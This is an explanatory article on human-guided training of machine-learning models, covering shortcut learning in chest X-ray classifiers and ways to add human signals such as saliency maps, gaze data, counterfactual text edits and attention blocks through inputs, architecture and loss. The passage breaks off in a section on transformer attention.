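# Human-guided training of machine-learning models: guidance through inputs, architecture and loss function

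## What does it mean to guide a model's training with human judgement?

Human-guided training is a family of machine-learning techniques in which people supply, along with each example's label, information about how a person would reach that label, such as the region of an X-ray that a radiologist examined or the words in a review that show what the reviewer thought. The developer then designs the training so that the model learns to rely on similar evidence. Researchers have tried this on tasks such as analyzing medical scans, detecting fake eyes presented to iris scanners, and detecting computer-generated faces. *Taking Training Seriously* (Coglianese and Crum, 2024) contrasts it with data-only training, in which a model learns from examples and labels alone, and argues that high-stakes uses of AI should rely on human-guided training.

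### Supervised training

Both kinds are forms of supervised training. The developer starts with inputs, such as chest X-rays, and a label for each, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input into a prediction, here a probability of pneumonia. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Cross-entropy, one common loss function, takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If an X-ray shows pneumonia, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1. Training computes the loss on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would lower it, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

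Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, write the whole procedure in one line:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; \theta)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its label, *D* the dataset, *L* the loss, θ the weights and Θ the set of all weight settings that the model's design allows. Training picks the setting with the lowest total loss. The expression doesn't specify how the model should get from *x* to *y*, so if two settings fit the labels equally well for different reasons, the loss gives no reason to prefer either.

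### Shortcuts

This omission matters in practice. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks (models built from many layers of simple weighted sums) on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested them on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A network could therefore lower its loss both by finding signs of disease in the lungs and by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital misclassified only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Among the features that influenced it most was the metal token that radiology technicians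 place in the corner of the picture, which often differed between sites.

The pneumonia results are AUC values. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of sick patients a model catches against its rate of false alarms. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient at 0.9 scores higher than all three healthy patients, and the patient at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

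The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals that had supplied its training data, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ranked X-rays solely by their hospital's pneumonia rate. This rule reached 0.861 on the two-hospital test, because in most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network reached only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

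They then created the imbalance deliberately, in artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the familiar hospitals, the usual kind of test, but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital's identity to predict pneumonia.

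It is less certain which mark the pneumonia model used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as having picked out the token itself, but the evidence for the token comes from the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals. Whichever mark the model used, correct labels would not have helped, because a perfectly labelled X-ray from Mount Sinai still shows which hospital it came from.

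Such a feature is a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features predicted the label perfectly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

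No test on pictures from the same source could have exposed this, because all three rules pass it. A shifted test can, because it uses data that differ from the training data, for instance data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The Indiana X-rays served as such a test. A larger dataset does not reliably solve the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets, and conclude that data cannot replace assumptions. Some assumptions are built into the model's design. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it could not have learned the position shortcut.

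Human guidance is another way of supplying the missing assumption. It assumes that the person's way of solving the task is the one worth copying. Geirhos and colleagues note that this is not always true, since in medicine one may want a model that does better than people.

### What people supply

For images, the guidance is usually a saliency map, which gives each point in the picture a value for how much it mattered. A human saliency map records what mattered to a person, while a model saliency map estimates what mattered to a model's output. The most common model saliency map in this field, the class activation map, comes from the last convolutional layer of the network. A developer can compare human and model maps of the same picture point by point.

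The most direct way to obtain a human map is to have people draw it. *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021) did this for presentation attack detection, which means telling a real eye from a fake or altered one shown to a scanner. Online annotators first chose which of eight types of image they were looking at, or "unsure", and then marked the regions that mattered. The researchers kept only the annotations from people who had named the type correctly. *CYBORG* (2021), which dealt with computer-generated faces, applied the same filter and averaged several people's drawings into one map per image. That left 1,821 annotated faces, 919 authentic and 902 synthetic. In an averaged map, a point that every annotator marked has the value 1 and a point that nobody marked has the value 0.

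The filter is sensible, but it cannot remove lucky guesses, and an annotator who guesses correctly may have marked regions that carry no information. This is a concern for faces. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that people recognise synthetic faces no better than chance.

Eye tracking requires less of the person, who does the task while a device records where they look. Commercial trackers often take 200 or more readings a second. Boyd and colleagues used recordings of doctors' gaze as they read chest X-rays. *VISER* (Dowling, Piland and colleagues, 2026) describes the processing for iris images. The researchers corrected each participant's readings for calibration errors, blurred the points where the gaze had rested into a continuous heatmap, and averaged the heatmaps of all participants. Tremors and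 involuntary jumps make gaze data noisy, so in some versions they also ran a clustering algorithm to discard points far from any group. Drawings are less noisy, but people make them deliberately and leave out much of what they looked at before reaching an answer.

Other signals do not include a map. An experimenter can collect reaction times by having people classify examples and recording how long each answer takes. A long delay suggests that an example is hard, but does not show which part of it causes the difficulty. Coglianese and Crum also mention games as a way to gather human information. For text, an annotator reads a passage, labels it and highlights the words that justify the label. The highlighted words are a rationale, a term for any part of an input that a person marks as the reason for its label. In "the acting is fine but the plot drags for two hours", the rationale for a negative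 label would be the second half.

Annotators can also label examples with named concepts, which are properties that people have words for. They go through a list of these and mark which ones each example has. For a chest X-ray, the list might include fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. The labels identify what is in the image but need not show where it is.

All of these take human time beyond what labeling requires, and Coglianese and Crum count this extra time among the main limits of the approach.

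### Where the guidance enters

Coglianese and Crum distinguish three ways to bring the human signal into training: augmented training data, architectural integration and loss integration.

When augmenting training data, the developer alters the inputs but leaves the model and the loss unchanged. If radiologists have marked the lungs, the developer can blur everything else, including the hospital's token, which then predicts much less.

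Architectural integration changes the internal structure of the model. Coglianese and Crum's example is an attention block, a component that gives some parts of an image more weight than others. Its designers modelled it on human vision and supplied it with human saliency maps. Coglianese and Crum call such changes invasive because each usually has to fit one particular architecture.

Loss integration adds a second penalty to the loss and leaves the inputs, and usually the architecture, unchanged. The first penalty is for wrong labels, and the second is for disagreement with the human signal, for example when the model's saliency map is bright on the token and the radiologist's map is dark there. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) calls these penalties task supervision and explanation supervision. Coglianese and Crum consider loss integration less invasive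 because it suits many kinds of model and adds little computation.

Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) made a similar division before Coglianese and Crum. Their survey, *Informed Machine Learning*, sorts ways of adding prior knowledge to machine learning by where the knowledge enters: the training data, the set of functions the model can represent (which includes its architecture), the learning algorithm (which includes the loss), or the finished model's output. Their definition of knowledge is much broader than marked images and covers eight forms, including physical equations, logical rules, simulations and human feedback. Interpretability is a large part of Coglianese and Crum's aim, whereas the survey's scheme treats it as a side effect, according to *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), an overview that uses the same four categories.

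Chen and colleagues use the formula above to identify nearly the same three places for guidance. In their taxonomy, expert feedback can change the dataset *D*, the loss *L* or the parameter space Θ. In one of their examples, a public official says that, other things equal, a project serving a larger population should be more likely to get funding. The developer can apply this remark in any of the three places, by adding or removing examples until the data show that pattern, adding a penalty for predictions that violate it, or restricting the search to weights that satisfy it. The taxonomy also separates general remarks about the domain from feedback on particular examples, which gives six categories.

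The two schemes classify some methods differently. Concept bottleneck models first predict human-named concepts and then compute their answer from those concepts alone. Chen and colleagues place them under changes to the loss because the concepts reach the model as extra information about each example. But such a model also needs a layer that holds the concepts and a final stage that receives only those concepts, so it fits more naturally under architecture in Coglianese and Crum's division. Chen and colleagues' taxonomy is also broader than human-guided training, since it concentrates on revising a model after a first round of training and counts the collection of further labels as a kind of expert feedback.

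### Guidance, more labels and later checks

The obvious alternative to guidance is to collect more labels. *Closing the AI-Loop* (Stübinger and Grosch, 2026) explains active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples whose labels are likely to be most informative, often those on which the model is least certain, and a person labels them. This can save a lot of work, but the person still contributes a label, which gives the model another pair of *x* and *y*. A thousand more X-rays from the same two hospitals would repeat the link between hospital and disease, though the same number from twenty other hospitals might break it.

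The comparison therefore depends on whether varied data exist, and sometimes they do not. Nobody can collect examples of an iris-scanner attack that has not been invented yet. Boyd and colleagues tried to estimate how much extra data it would take to match the benefit of human guidance. Training on data alone needed 2.4 times as much data to match their guided models on iris images and 6.1 times as much on chest X-rays. For synthetic faces, extra samples did not close the gap. Boyd and colleagues developed the guidance method themselves, and the ratios are specific to their datasets. More varied extra images could have produced lower ratios.

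Checking a finished model differs from guiding its training because it leaves the weights unchanged. The last of the four places in von Rueden and colleagues' survey is a check of this kind, in which a developer compares the model's outputs with existing knowledge and discards or flags those that conflict with it. A shifted test is also a check, as is a radiologist examining a model's saliency map. If the map is bright on the metal token, the radiologist has found a fault, but someone still has to retrain or withdraw the model.

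Guidance acts while the weights are still changing, but the model still needs to be checked after training. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues examined, the token was only the most visible clue to the hospital. They divided each image into 49 regions, and their network could identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average. A radiologist's map that steered the pneumonia model away from the corners and towards the lungs could therefore have left much of the shortcut in place.

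## How can guidance enter through the training inputs?

Guiding a model through its training data leaves the architecture and the loss unchanged, so the same altered data can train almost any kind of model. An auditor can also compare a blurred X-ray or an edited review with the original to see what the developer changed, which is far easier than tracing the effect of a new penalty in the loss through millions of weights.

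Researchers have blurred the parts of training inputs that people ignored, added copies of an example with a misleading part varied, and asked people to rewrite texts until the correct label changes. The finished models take ordinary inputs, so they need no human signal after training. If a model instead takes the human signal as an extra input, someone has to keep supplying it.

### Blurring what people ignored

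*Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* used annotators' drawings to decide which parts of an iris image to blur. The annotators were 150 people associated with the University of Notre Dame, with no training in examining irises. For each image, they judged whether the eye was real or had a particular kind of abnormality, and marked at least five regions that supported their answer. About five people saw each image. An answer counted as correct if it distinguished real from abnormal, even if it gave the wrong kind of abnormality. This left 765 images with usable annotations.

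A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and its width σ sets how far the averaging reaches. The researchers set the width at each point from the fraction ρ of annotators who had marked it:

$$\sigma = \frac{(\sigma_{\max}(1-\rho))^4}{\sigma_{\max}^3} = \sigma_{\max}(1-\rho)^4$$

Suppose σ_max is 16 and five people annotated the image. A point that nobody marked gets a blur of width 16. Because of the fourth power, the width falls to about 6.6 if one person marked the point and to about 2.1 if two did. A point that all five marked stays sharp. The researchers first smoothed the annotation map, because the network could learn a hard edge between sharp and blurred areas as a feature. They made eight versions of every image, with σ_max running from 2 to 16.

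For comparison, a second network of the same design was trained on the same 765 images without the annotations. Its training set also included copies blurred evenly at the same eight levels, so that any general benefit of blur would appear in both networks. A third network was trained on a much larger set of unannotated images.

To measure performance on unknown attacks, the researchers ran seven experiments. In each, they left one type of abnormal eye, such as paper printouts or patterned contact lenses, out of training and tested whether the network could tell that type from real eyes. They trained every network ten times. The guided network had a better ROC curve than the unguided one in all seven experiments, and the network with the large dataset did better than both. Patterned lenses and computer-generated irises, which resemble real eyes most closely, remained the hardest to detect.

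The researchers also used the 12,432 test images from LivDet-Iris 2020, a public competition in detecting fake irises. The images included one kind of attack absent from training, an eye shown on a display. The competition ranked entries by the average of two error rates.

| Training | Attacks accepted | Real eyes rejected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 765 images, no guidance | 3.66% | 93.08% | 48.37% |
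| 765 images, guided blur | 24.14% | 8.61% | 16.37% |
| 93,190 images, no guidance | 21.74% | 0.47% | 11.1% |
| Competition winner | 59.10% | 0.46% | 29.78% |

The unguided network accepted few attacks because it called nearly every eye fake. The competition fixed the decision threshold at 0.5. This network might have had a better average with another threshold, so the drop from 48.37% to 16.37% probably overstates the benefit of guidance. The seven experiments with unknown attacks are more convincing because their ROC curves cover every threshold. Guidance also made up for much of the missing data.

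Blurring also has drawbacks. If people overlook a useful detail, the developer blurs it out and the model cannot learn from it. The annotators here were not very reliable, as they recognised only 56.3% of the real eyes as real. In a chest X-ray, blurring everything outside the lungs would also blur the outline of the heart. Yet blurring removes only fine detail, so a large metal token might remain as a smudge that still identifies the hospital. Blacking out the background would remove the smudge, but it would also remove more of the useful evidence than blurring does.

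Blurring also creates a mismatch between training and use. The guided network trained only on partly blurred images, but a scanner produces sharp ones. This did little visible harm in the iris tests, but it could elsewhere, for instance if annotators tended to mark different places on real and fake eyes. The position of the sharp patch would then predict the label during training, but the scanner's images would have no such patch. Boyd and colleagues later compared the two routes and found that guidance worked better in the loss function than in altered images.

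### Adding copies in which the shortcut varies

A developer can also keep the misleading part of an image and break its link with the label. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a way of doing this that they call explanatory interactive learning. It adds explanations and corrections to active learning. Each round has five steps:

1. The program selects an unlabelled example, usually one on which the model is uncertain.
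2. The model predicts a label, and the program shows the person the prediction together with an explanation, such as the regions or words that contributed most to it.
3. The person checks both. If the label is wrong, they give the right one. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, they mark the irrelevant part.
4. For each marked part, the program makes one or more copies of the example, changes only that part (to random values, for instance) and keeps the label.
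5. The program adds the example and its copies to the training data and trains the model again.

The explanations come from LIME, an existing method that works with any classifier. LIME creates many variants of an example with different parts removed, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The parts with large weights in the formula make up the explanation.

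Suppose a model correctly predicts pneumonia, but the explanation highlights the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. The radiologist marks the token, and the program adds copies of the X-ray to the training data with other patterns in that corner, all labelled "pneumonia". A model that relies on the token will get some of these copies wrong, so training pushes it to use other features.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier with score $w_1a + w_2b$, where feature *a* is relevant and feature *b* is not. Suppose two copies of an example have the same *a* but different values *b* and *b′*. If training gives both copies the same score, then $w_2(b - b') = 0$, so $w_2$ must be zero. Teso and Kersting show that their copies approximately impose this condition on classifiers trained to keep a wide margin between the classes.

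One test of the idea used 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, each with a 4×4 patch in a random corner. The shade of the patch depended on the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the labels alone reached 48% accuracy. Adding one copy of each training picture, with random values in the patch, raised accuracy to 82%. With more copies, the network did slightly better than the 85% reached with an explanation loss, which penalizes a network for relying on regions that a person has marked as irrelevant.

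A program, rather than a person, supplied these corrections. It knew where every patch was and covered the whole training set without mistakes or omissions. The figures therefore show what perfect corrections can achieve in an easy case, where the shortcut occupies a few known pixels and does not overlap the clothes. Teso and Kersting recruited 17 students for a separate questionnaire, but the students only judged whether a model had learned a rule.

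Another of their experiments used 5×5 grids of coloured pixels. A grid was positive if its four corners had the same colour, or if the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In every grid either both rules held or neither did, so labels alone could not show which rule the person had in mind. Corrections could show this, and they steered a linear classifier that tends to use as few features as possible towards whichever rule the simulated person preferred. They had little effect on a similar classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features. So although any model can train on the extra copies, some respond to them much less than others.

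The method also depends on the explanation, because a person can correct only what it shows. If LIME misses the shortcut, the program makes no copies that vary it.

### Rewriting a text until its label changes

With text, researchers have mostly changed the relevant part of an example and its label, and left the rest alone. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired online workers to rewrite film reviews. A worker who received a negative review had to make it positive while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The result is counterfactually augmented data, which combines original examples with edited versions that have a different label.

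To make a negative review positive, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a scene in a sports movie and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. From the original alone, a model could have learned to associate "sports" with negative reviews. With both versions in the training data, the word appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label, while the adjective and the rating differ. The worker didn't have to know that "sports" was a possible shortcut. Simple models trained on the original data did learn such associations, giving high weight to "horror" as a sign of a negative review and to "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Both words lost their predictive value once the researchers combined the original and edited reviews.

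Kaushik and colleagues collected 1,707 edited reviews for training. They paid 65 cents for each edited review, which took about five minutes to produce in pilot studies. They compared models trained on both the originals and the edits with models trained on the same total number of reviews, about 3,400, all of them original. The table gives the accuracy in percent for three of their five models. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses word counts, the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that processes the words in order, and BERT is a larger network that had already been trained on a lot of general text.

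| Model | Training reviews | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 81.8 |
| SVM | Originals and edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | Originals only | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 78.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | Originals and edits | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
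| BERT | Originals and edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 89.4 |

The gains on edited reviews are the largest but the least informative, because the same pool of workers wrote the edited reviews for both training and testing. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so a model could gain just by learning the workers' style. The Amazon and Yelp columns are a better guide, since nobody edited those reviews. Across five models and three outside sources of text, the edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 percentage points on those sources but lost 1.7 points on ordinary film reviews.

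### Where edited text fails

The results were worse in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues had collected edited examples for this task too. Huang, Liu and Bowman tested their value in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but with more text in its general training, on 8,300 of these examples, originals and edits together, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. When they tested both on sentences from other kinds of writing, the edited data gave no advantage.

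Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding 6,600 new ordinary examples would have helped as much. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the edits lack variety. An edited sentence repeats most of the original, and the edited dataset had only about 70% as many distinct short word sequences as the ordinary one. They see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker as long as writing a new example.

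*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how edits can do harm. In its example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is that the two children near the lady are eating something, which the premise implies. A worker turns this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word in the hypothesis now appears with both labels, including "two". But the number also matters, because changing "two" to "three" would have produced a contradiction too. This kind of edit therefore makes "two" look as useless as an irrelevant word like "sports".

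Joshi and He work this out for a linear model. Some of its features are reliable, meaning that their relation to the label is the same in all data, and others are shortcuts. If every edit changes all the reliable features and none of the shortcuts, the trained model gives the shortcuts zero weight, which is the ideal result. Now split the reliable features into two groups and let the edits change only the first. The second group then looks exactly like a shortcut, and the model gives it zero weight too. Whether this does more harm than good depends on how much of the reliable signal the edits cover. Joshi and He measure this by $\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$, the strength of the edited features, on a scale where all the reliable features together have strength 1 and the shortcuts are equally strong. The model does worse with the edits than without them if

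$$\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

In this simplified setting, edits that cover less than about three quarters of the reliable signal are worse than no edits. Real language doesn't divide neatly into features, and the exact figure applies only to this model.

However, the same problem appears in real data. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. A model trained on edits that insert words reached 79.3% accuracy on new examples of that type, while a model trained on ordinary data reached 74.9%. On edits that add or remove a negation, the first model reached only 55.0% and the second 69.3%. Training on a mixture of types raised accuracy on outside text, even with the total still at 1,400 examples.

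The full collection of edits beat ordinary data on outside text only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. The effect also depended on the model. On outside text, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the noise, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa, which was more heavily pretrained, could already pick up the reliable features from ordinary examples.

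Edits can even strengthen a shortcut. In ordinary inference data, hypotheses with a word like "not" are contradictions more often than chance, because people asked to write a contradiction often negate something. Workers who edit sentences do this too, and the link between negation and contradiction was stronger in the edited data. On examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training data to 55.7% with edited data. Huang and colleagues also found that models trained on edited data did worst on tests involving negation.

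These findings don't refute the results on film reviews, where BERT did improve on text from other sources. The difference may be due to length. Turning a whole review from negative to positive usually requires changing several opinion words, whereas a single change is enough for a one-sentence hypothesis. In both tasks, the benefit depends on how well the edits cover the different features that matter to the label, and asking workers for the smallest possible change tends to reduce that coverage.

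One response is to allow larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write variants of film reviews that differ more from the originals but still resemble them. Training on these variants improved sentiment classification both on text similar to the training data and on text from other sources, and in some settings they worked better than human edits. However, a person no longer decides what to change, so much of the human contribution is lost.

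*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fully automated method for photographs. An algorithm finds the regions whose removal moves the network's prediction from the correct class towards a rival, for example from goose to coot. It fills those regions with blurred or averaged colour, keeps the label, and adds the result to the training data, so the network must find other evidence that the bird is a goose. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains for one network of 5.70% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a version of it with a shifted distribution of images.

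This shows that altered images can improve a model even when no person chooses which regions to alter. A study that credits its gains to human guidance therefore needs a comparison with regions chosen in some other way. The iris study compared guided blur with even blur over the whole image. It did not test sharp patches placed at random or by an algorithm, so its results do not show how much of the benefit came from the annotators' knowledge.

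### Giving the model the human signal as an input

A developer can also supply the guidance signal alongside the unaltered image. Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *GazeXPErT*, using whole-body cancer scans that combine PET, which shows where tissue is taking up a lot of sugar, with CT, which shows the anatomy. A trainee and a specialist each read all 346 scans while a tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second. For each point in the three-dimensional scan, the researchers counted how many gaze readings landed there. They added the resulting map as an extra input channel to a standard segmentation network, which marks the points that belong to a tumour. A channel is a grid of values, like the separate red, green and blue grids in a colour photograph.

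They measured the result with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect match scores 1. If the label covers 100 points, the network marks 120, and 66 are in both, the score is 132/220, or 0.6. The average score over five splits of the data into training and test scans rose from 0.601 without gaze to 0.682 with it. The share of detections that were real tumours rose from 0.506 to 0.665, and the share of tumours found rose from 0.774 to 0.857.

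These gains are hard to interpret because the labels also depended on the readers' gaze. To label a tumour, a reader looked at it and pressed a key. The software then proposed the box nearest to the last gaze point, and the reader could accept, reject or resize it. The gaze map for a scan therefore includes the readers' glances at the tumours they then labelled, and the network is scored on how well it matches those labels. Readers spent less than 8% of their time looking at tumours, so the map is far from a copy of the labels. Still, Wu and colleagues call the result a feasibility signal and say that they cannot separate a real benefit from biases that the gaze and the labels share. A stricter test is possible because the scans came from a public dataset for which other people had already outlined the tumours.

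The network has an input channel for the gaze map, so it needs gaze data in use as well as in training, and Wu and colleagues supplied gaze maps for the test scans too. This makes the comparison with the iris study misleading, because the guided iris network worked from the image alone, while the gaze network received new information from an expert about every scan. To get the higher score, a hospital would need a radiologist to read each scan in front of an eye tracker first. This took a median of 191 seconds in the study's simplified set-up, and by then the reader had already found and marked the tumours. The network might still save time on drawing their exact outlines.

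## How can guidance be built into the architecture?

Altering the training data pushes a model towards the intended solution, but training can still reach a different solution if that one has a lower loss. The architecture can impose a hard constraint, which is a rule the model cannot break whatever its weights. The trained model then follows the rule on every input, even one unlike anything in the training data. A soft constraint is only a preference, usually a penalty in the loss, and the trained model may partly violate it to fit the labels better.

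A monotonic network is a simple example of a hard constraint. If every weight is non-negative and every activation function (the function that a network applies to each weighted sum) is increasing, the output cannot fall when an input rises. Take a network with one intermediate layer that scores funding proposals:

$$s(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_j\,\phi'(\cdot)\,w_{ji}$$

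The expression on the right is the rate at which the score changes as input $x_i$ rises. Every factor in it is zero or positive, so the rate cannot be negative, and further layers add only non-negative factors. To keep a weight non-negative, a developer can store an unrestricted number *a* and use $e^a$ as the weight.

This would satisfy the public official from the earlier example, who wanted projects that serve more people to be more likely to get funding, other things equal. Inputs that may raise or lower the score can have unrestricted weights in the first layer without breaking the guarantee for population. With a soft constraint, the developer would instead penalise the model whenever increasing the population in a training proposal lowered its score. The penalty covers only the proposals that are checked, and the trained model might still violate the constraint on some of them if past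 awards favoured small villages.

If a hard constraint is wrong, data cannot correct it. If a developer requires a risk score to rise with body temperature, the model can never score hypothermia as riskier than a normal temperature, however many cases of hypothermia the training data contain. A constraint can also rule out relationships the developer meant to allow. For example, with the most common activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, a network with non-negative weights can represent curves that get steeper but not curves that level off.

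Most human guidance, like a radiologist's sense of where to look, cannot be expressed as the sign of a weight. For images, researchers have therefore built components that a human signal can steer, such as attention blocks and layers of named concepts.

### An attention block and the maps that train it

Coglianese and Crum's example of architectural integration is the global-and-local attention block, which Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) designed in *Learning what and where to attend*. Linsley's team inserted the block at six layers of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. At these layers, the network represents a picture as a 14×14 grid with many channels, each recording how strongly one feature, such as a furry texture, appears at each position. The block multiplies each of these values by a number between −1 and 1, which it computes through two pathways.

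The global pathway averages each channel over the whole picture and passes the averages through a small network. This gives one number $g_c$ per channel, which reflects how much that feature matters in this picture. The local pathway combines the channels at each position into one number $S_{hw}$, which reflects how much that position matters. The block then combines the two:

$$A_{hwc} = \tanh\big(a_c(g_c + S_{hw}) + m_c\,g_c S_{hw}\big)$$

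The weights $a_c$ and $m_c$ control how much the sum and the product of the two numbers, respectively, contribute to the multiplier. Suppose both weights are 1 and the fur channel has $g_c = 0.8$. At a position with $S_{hw} = 0.5$, the multiplier is tanh(1.7), or about 0.94, so the fur signal passes almost unchanged. At a position with $S_{hw} = -0.6$, the multiplier is about −0.27, which weakens the signal and reverses its sign.

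The design borrows from theories of human vision, but the block contains no human knowledge about any picture. If a developer trains it on labels alone, it learns whichever multipliers reduce the classification loss. Linsley and colleagues supplied the human knowledge through a second loss term. They reduced *A* to a single map for each layer, rescaled it and the human map to the same overall size, and penalised the distance between them. Coglianese and Crum's example therefore belongs partly under loss integration, because the architecture produces the map but the second loss term pushes it towards the human one.

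The human maps came from ClickMe, an online game. Players saw a photograph with its category written above it and painted over the parts most useful for recognising the object. A network received only the painted parts and had seven seconds to name the object. Players earned more points for faster recognition, and the top scorers won prizes. In 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Two players' maps of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different photographs. In a separate test, people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. They needed to see only 6% of the pixels to reach their best accuracy when those were the pixels ClickMe players had favoured.

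Linsley and colleagues then trained several networks on the photographs from the game. The table shows how often each network chose the wrong one of 1,000 categories, and how similar its internal maps were to the players' maps. A similarity of 100 means that the network's maps matched the players' maps as closely as the players' maps matched each other.

| Network | Wrong category | Similarity to human maps |
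|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.68% | 43.61 |
| ResNet-50, human maps but no block | 61.32% | 31.18 |
| With block, labels only | 53.90% | 64.21 |
| With block, rectangles around the painted areas | 58.14% | 76.42 |
| With block, human maps | 49.29% | 88.56 |

The block alone cut the error by 9.8 percentage points, and the human maps cut it by another 4.6. Replacing the detailed maps with rectangles gave worse results than using no maps, so the benefit depended on fine detail. In a larger experiment with 1.28 million photographs, about 16% of which had maps, the guidance reduced the error only from 27.28% to 26.17%. The larger training set and the smaller share of photographs with maps could each explain the smaller gain.

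The higher similarity is unsurprising, because the loss penalised dissimilarity. A stronger test used 2,055 photographs from another collection, in which other people had outlined the objects. Linsley and colleagues measured the overlap between the network's attention and the outlined object as a fraction of the total area the two covered. This fraction was 0.26 for the guided network and 0.03 for the same network trained without human maps.

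Attention is a soft constraint in this design. ResNet-50 has connections that carry a layer's input around the block and add it back, so information from a position that the block sets to zero can still reach later layers. The block also has to suit the network, since Linsley and colleagues chose the six layers for their level of detail. A later method, the neural harmonizer, reuses the ClickMe maps in the loss without this block.

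### Gaze as a sequence

ClickMe maps, like gaze heatmaps, discard the order in which people look. A transformer can use this order, because it processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent one piece of the input. For an image, each token represents a square patch. Attention in a transformer updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens:

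$$\text{update}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

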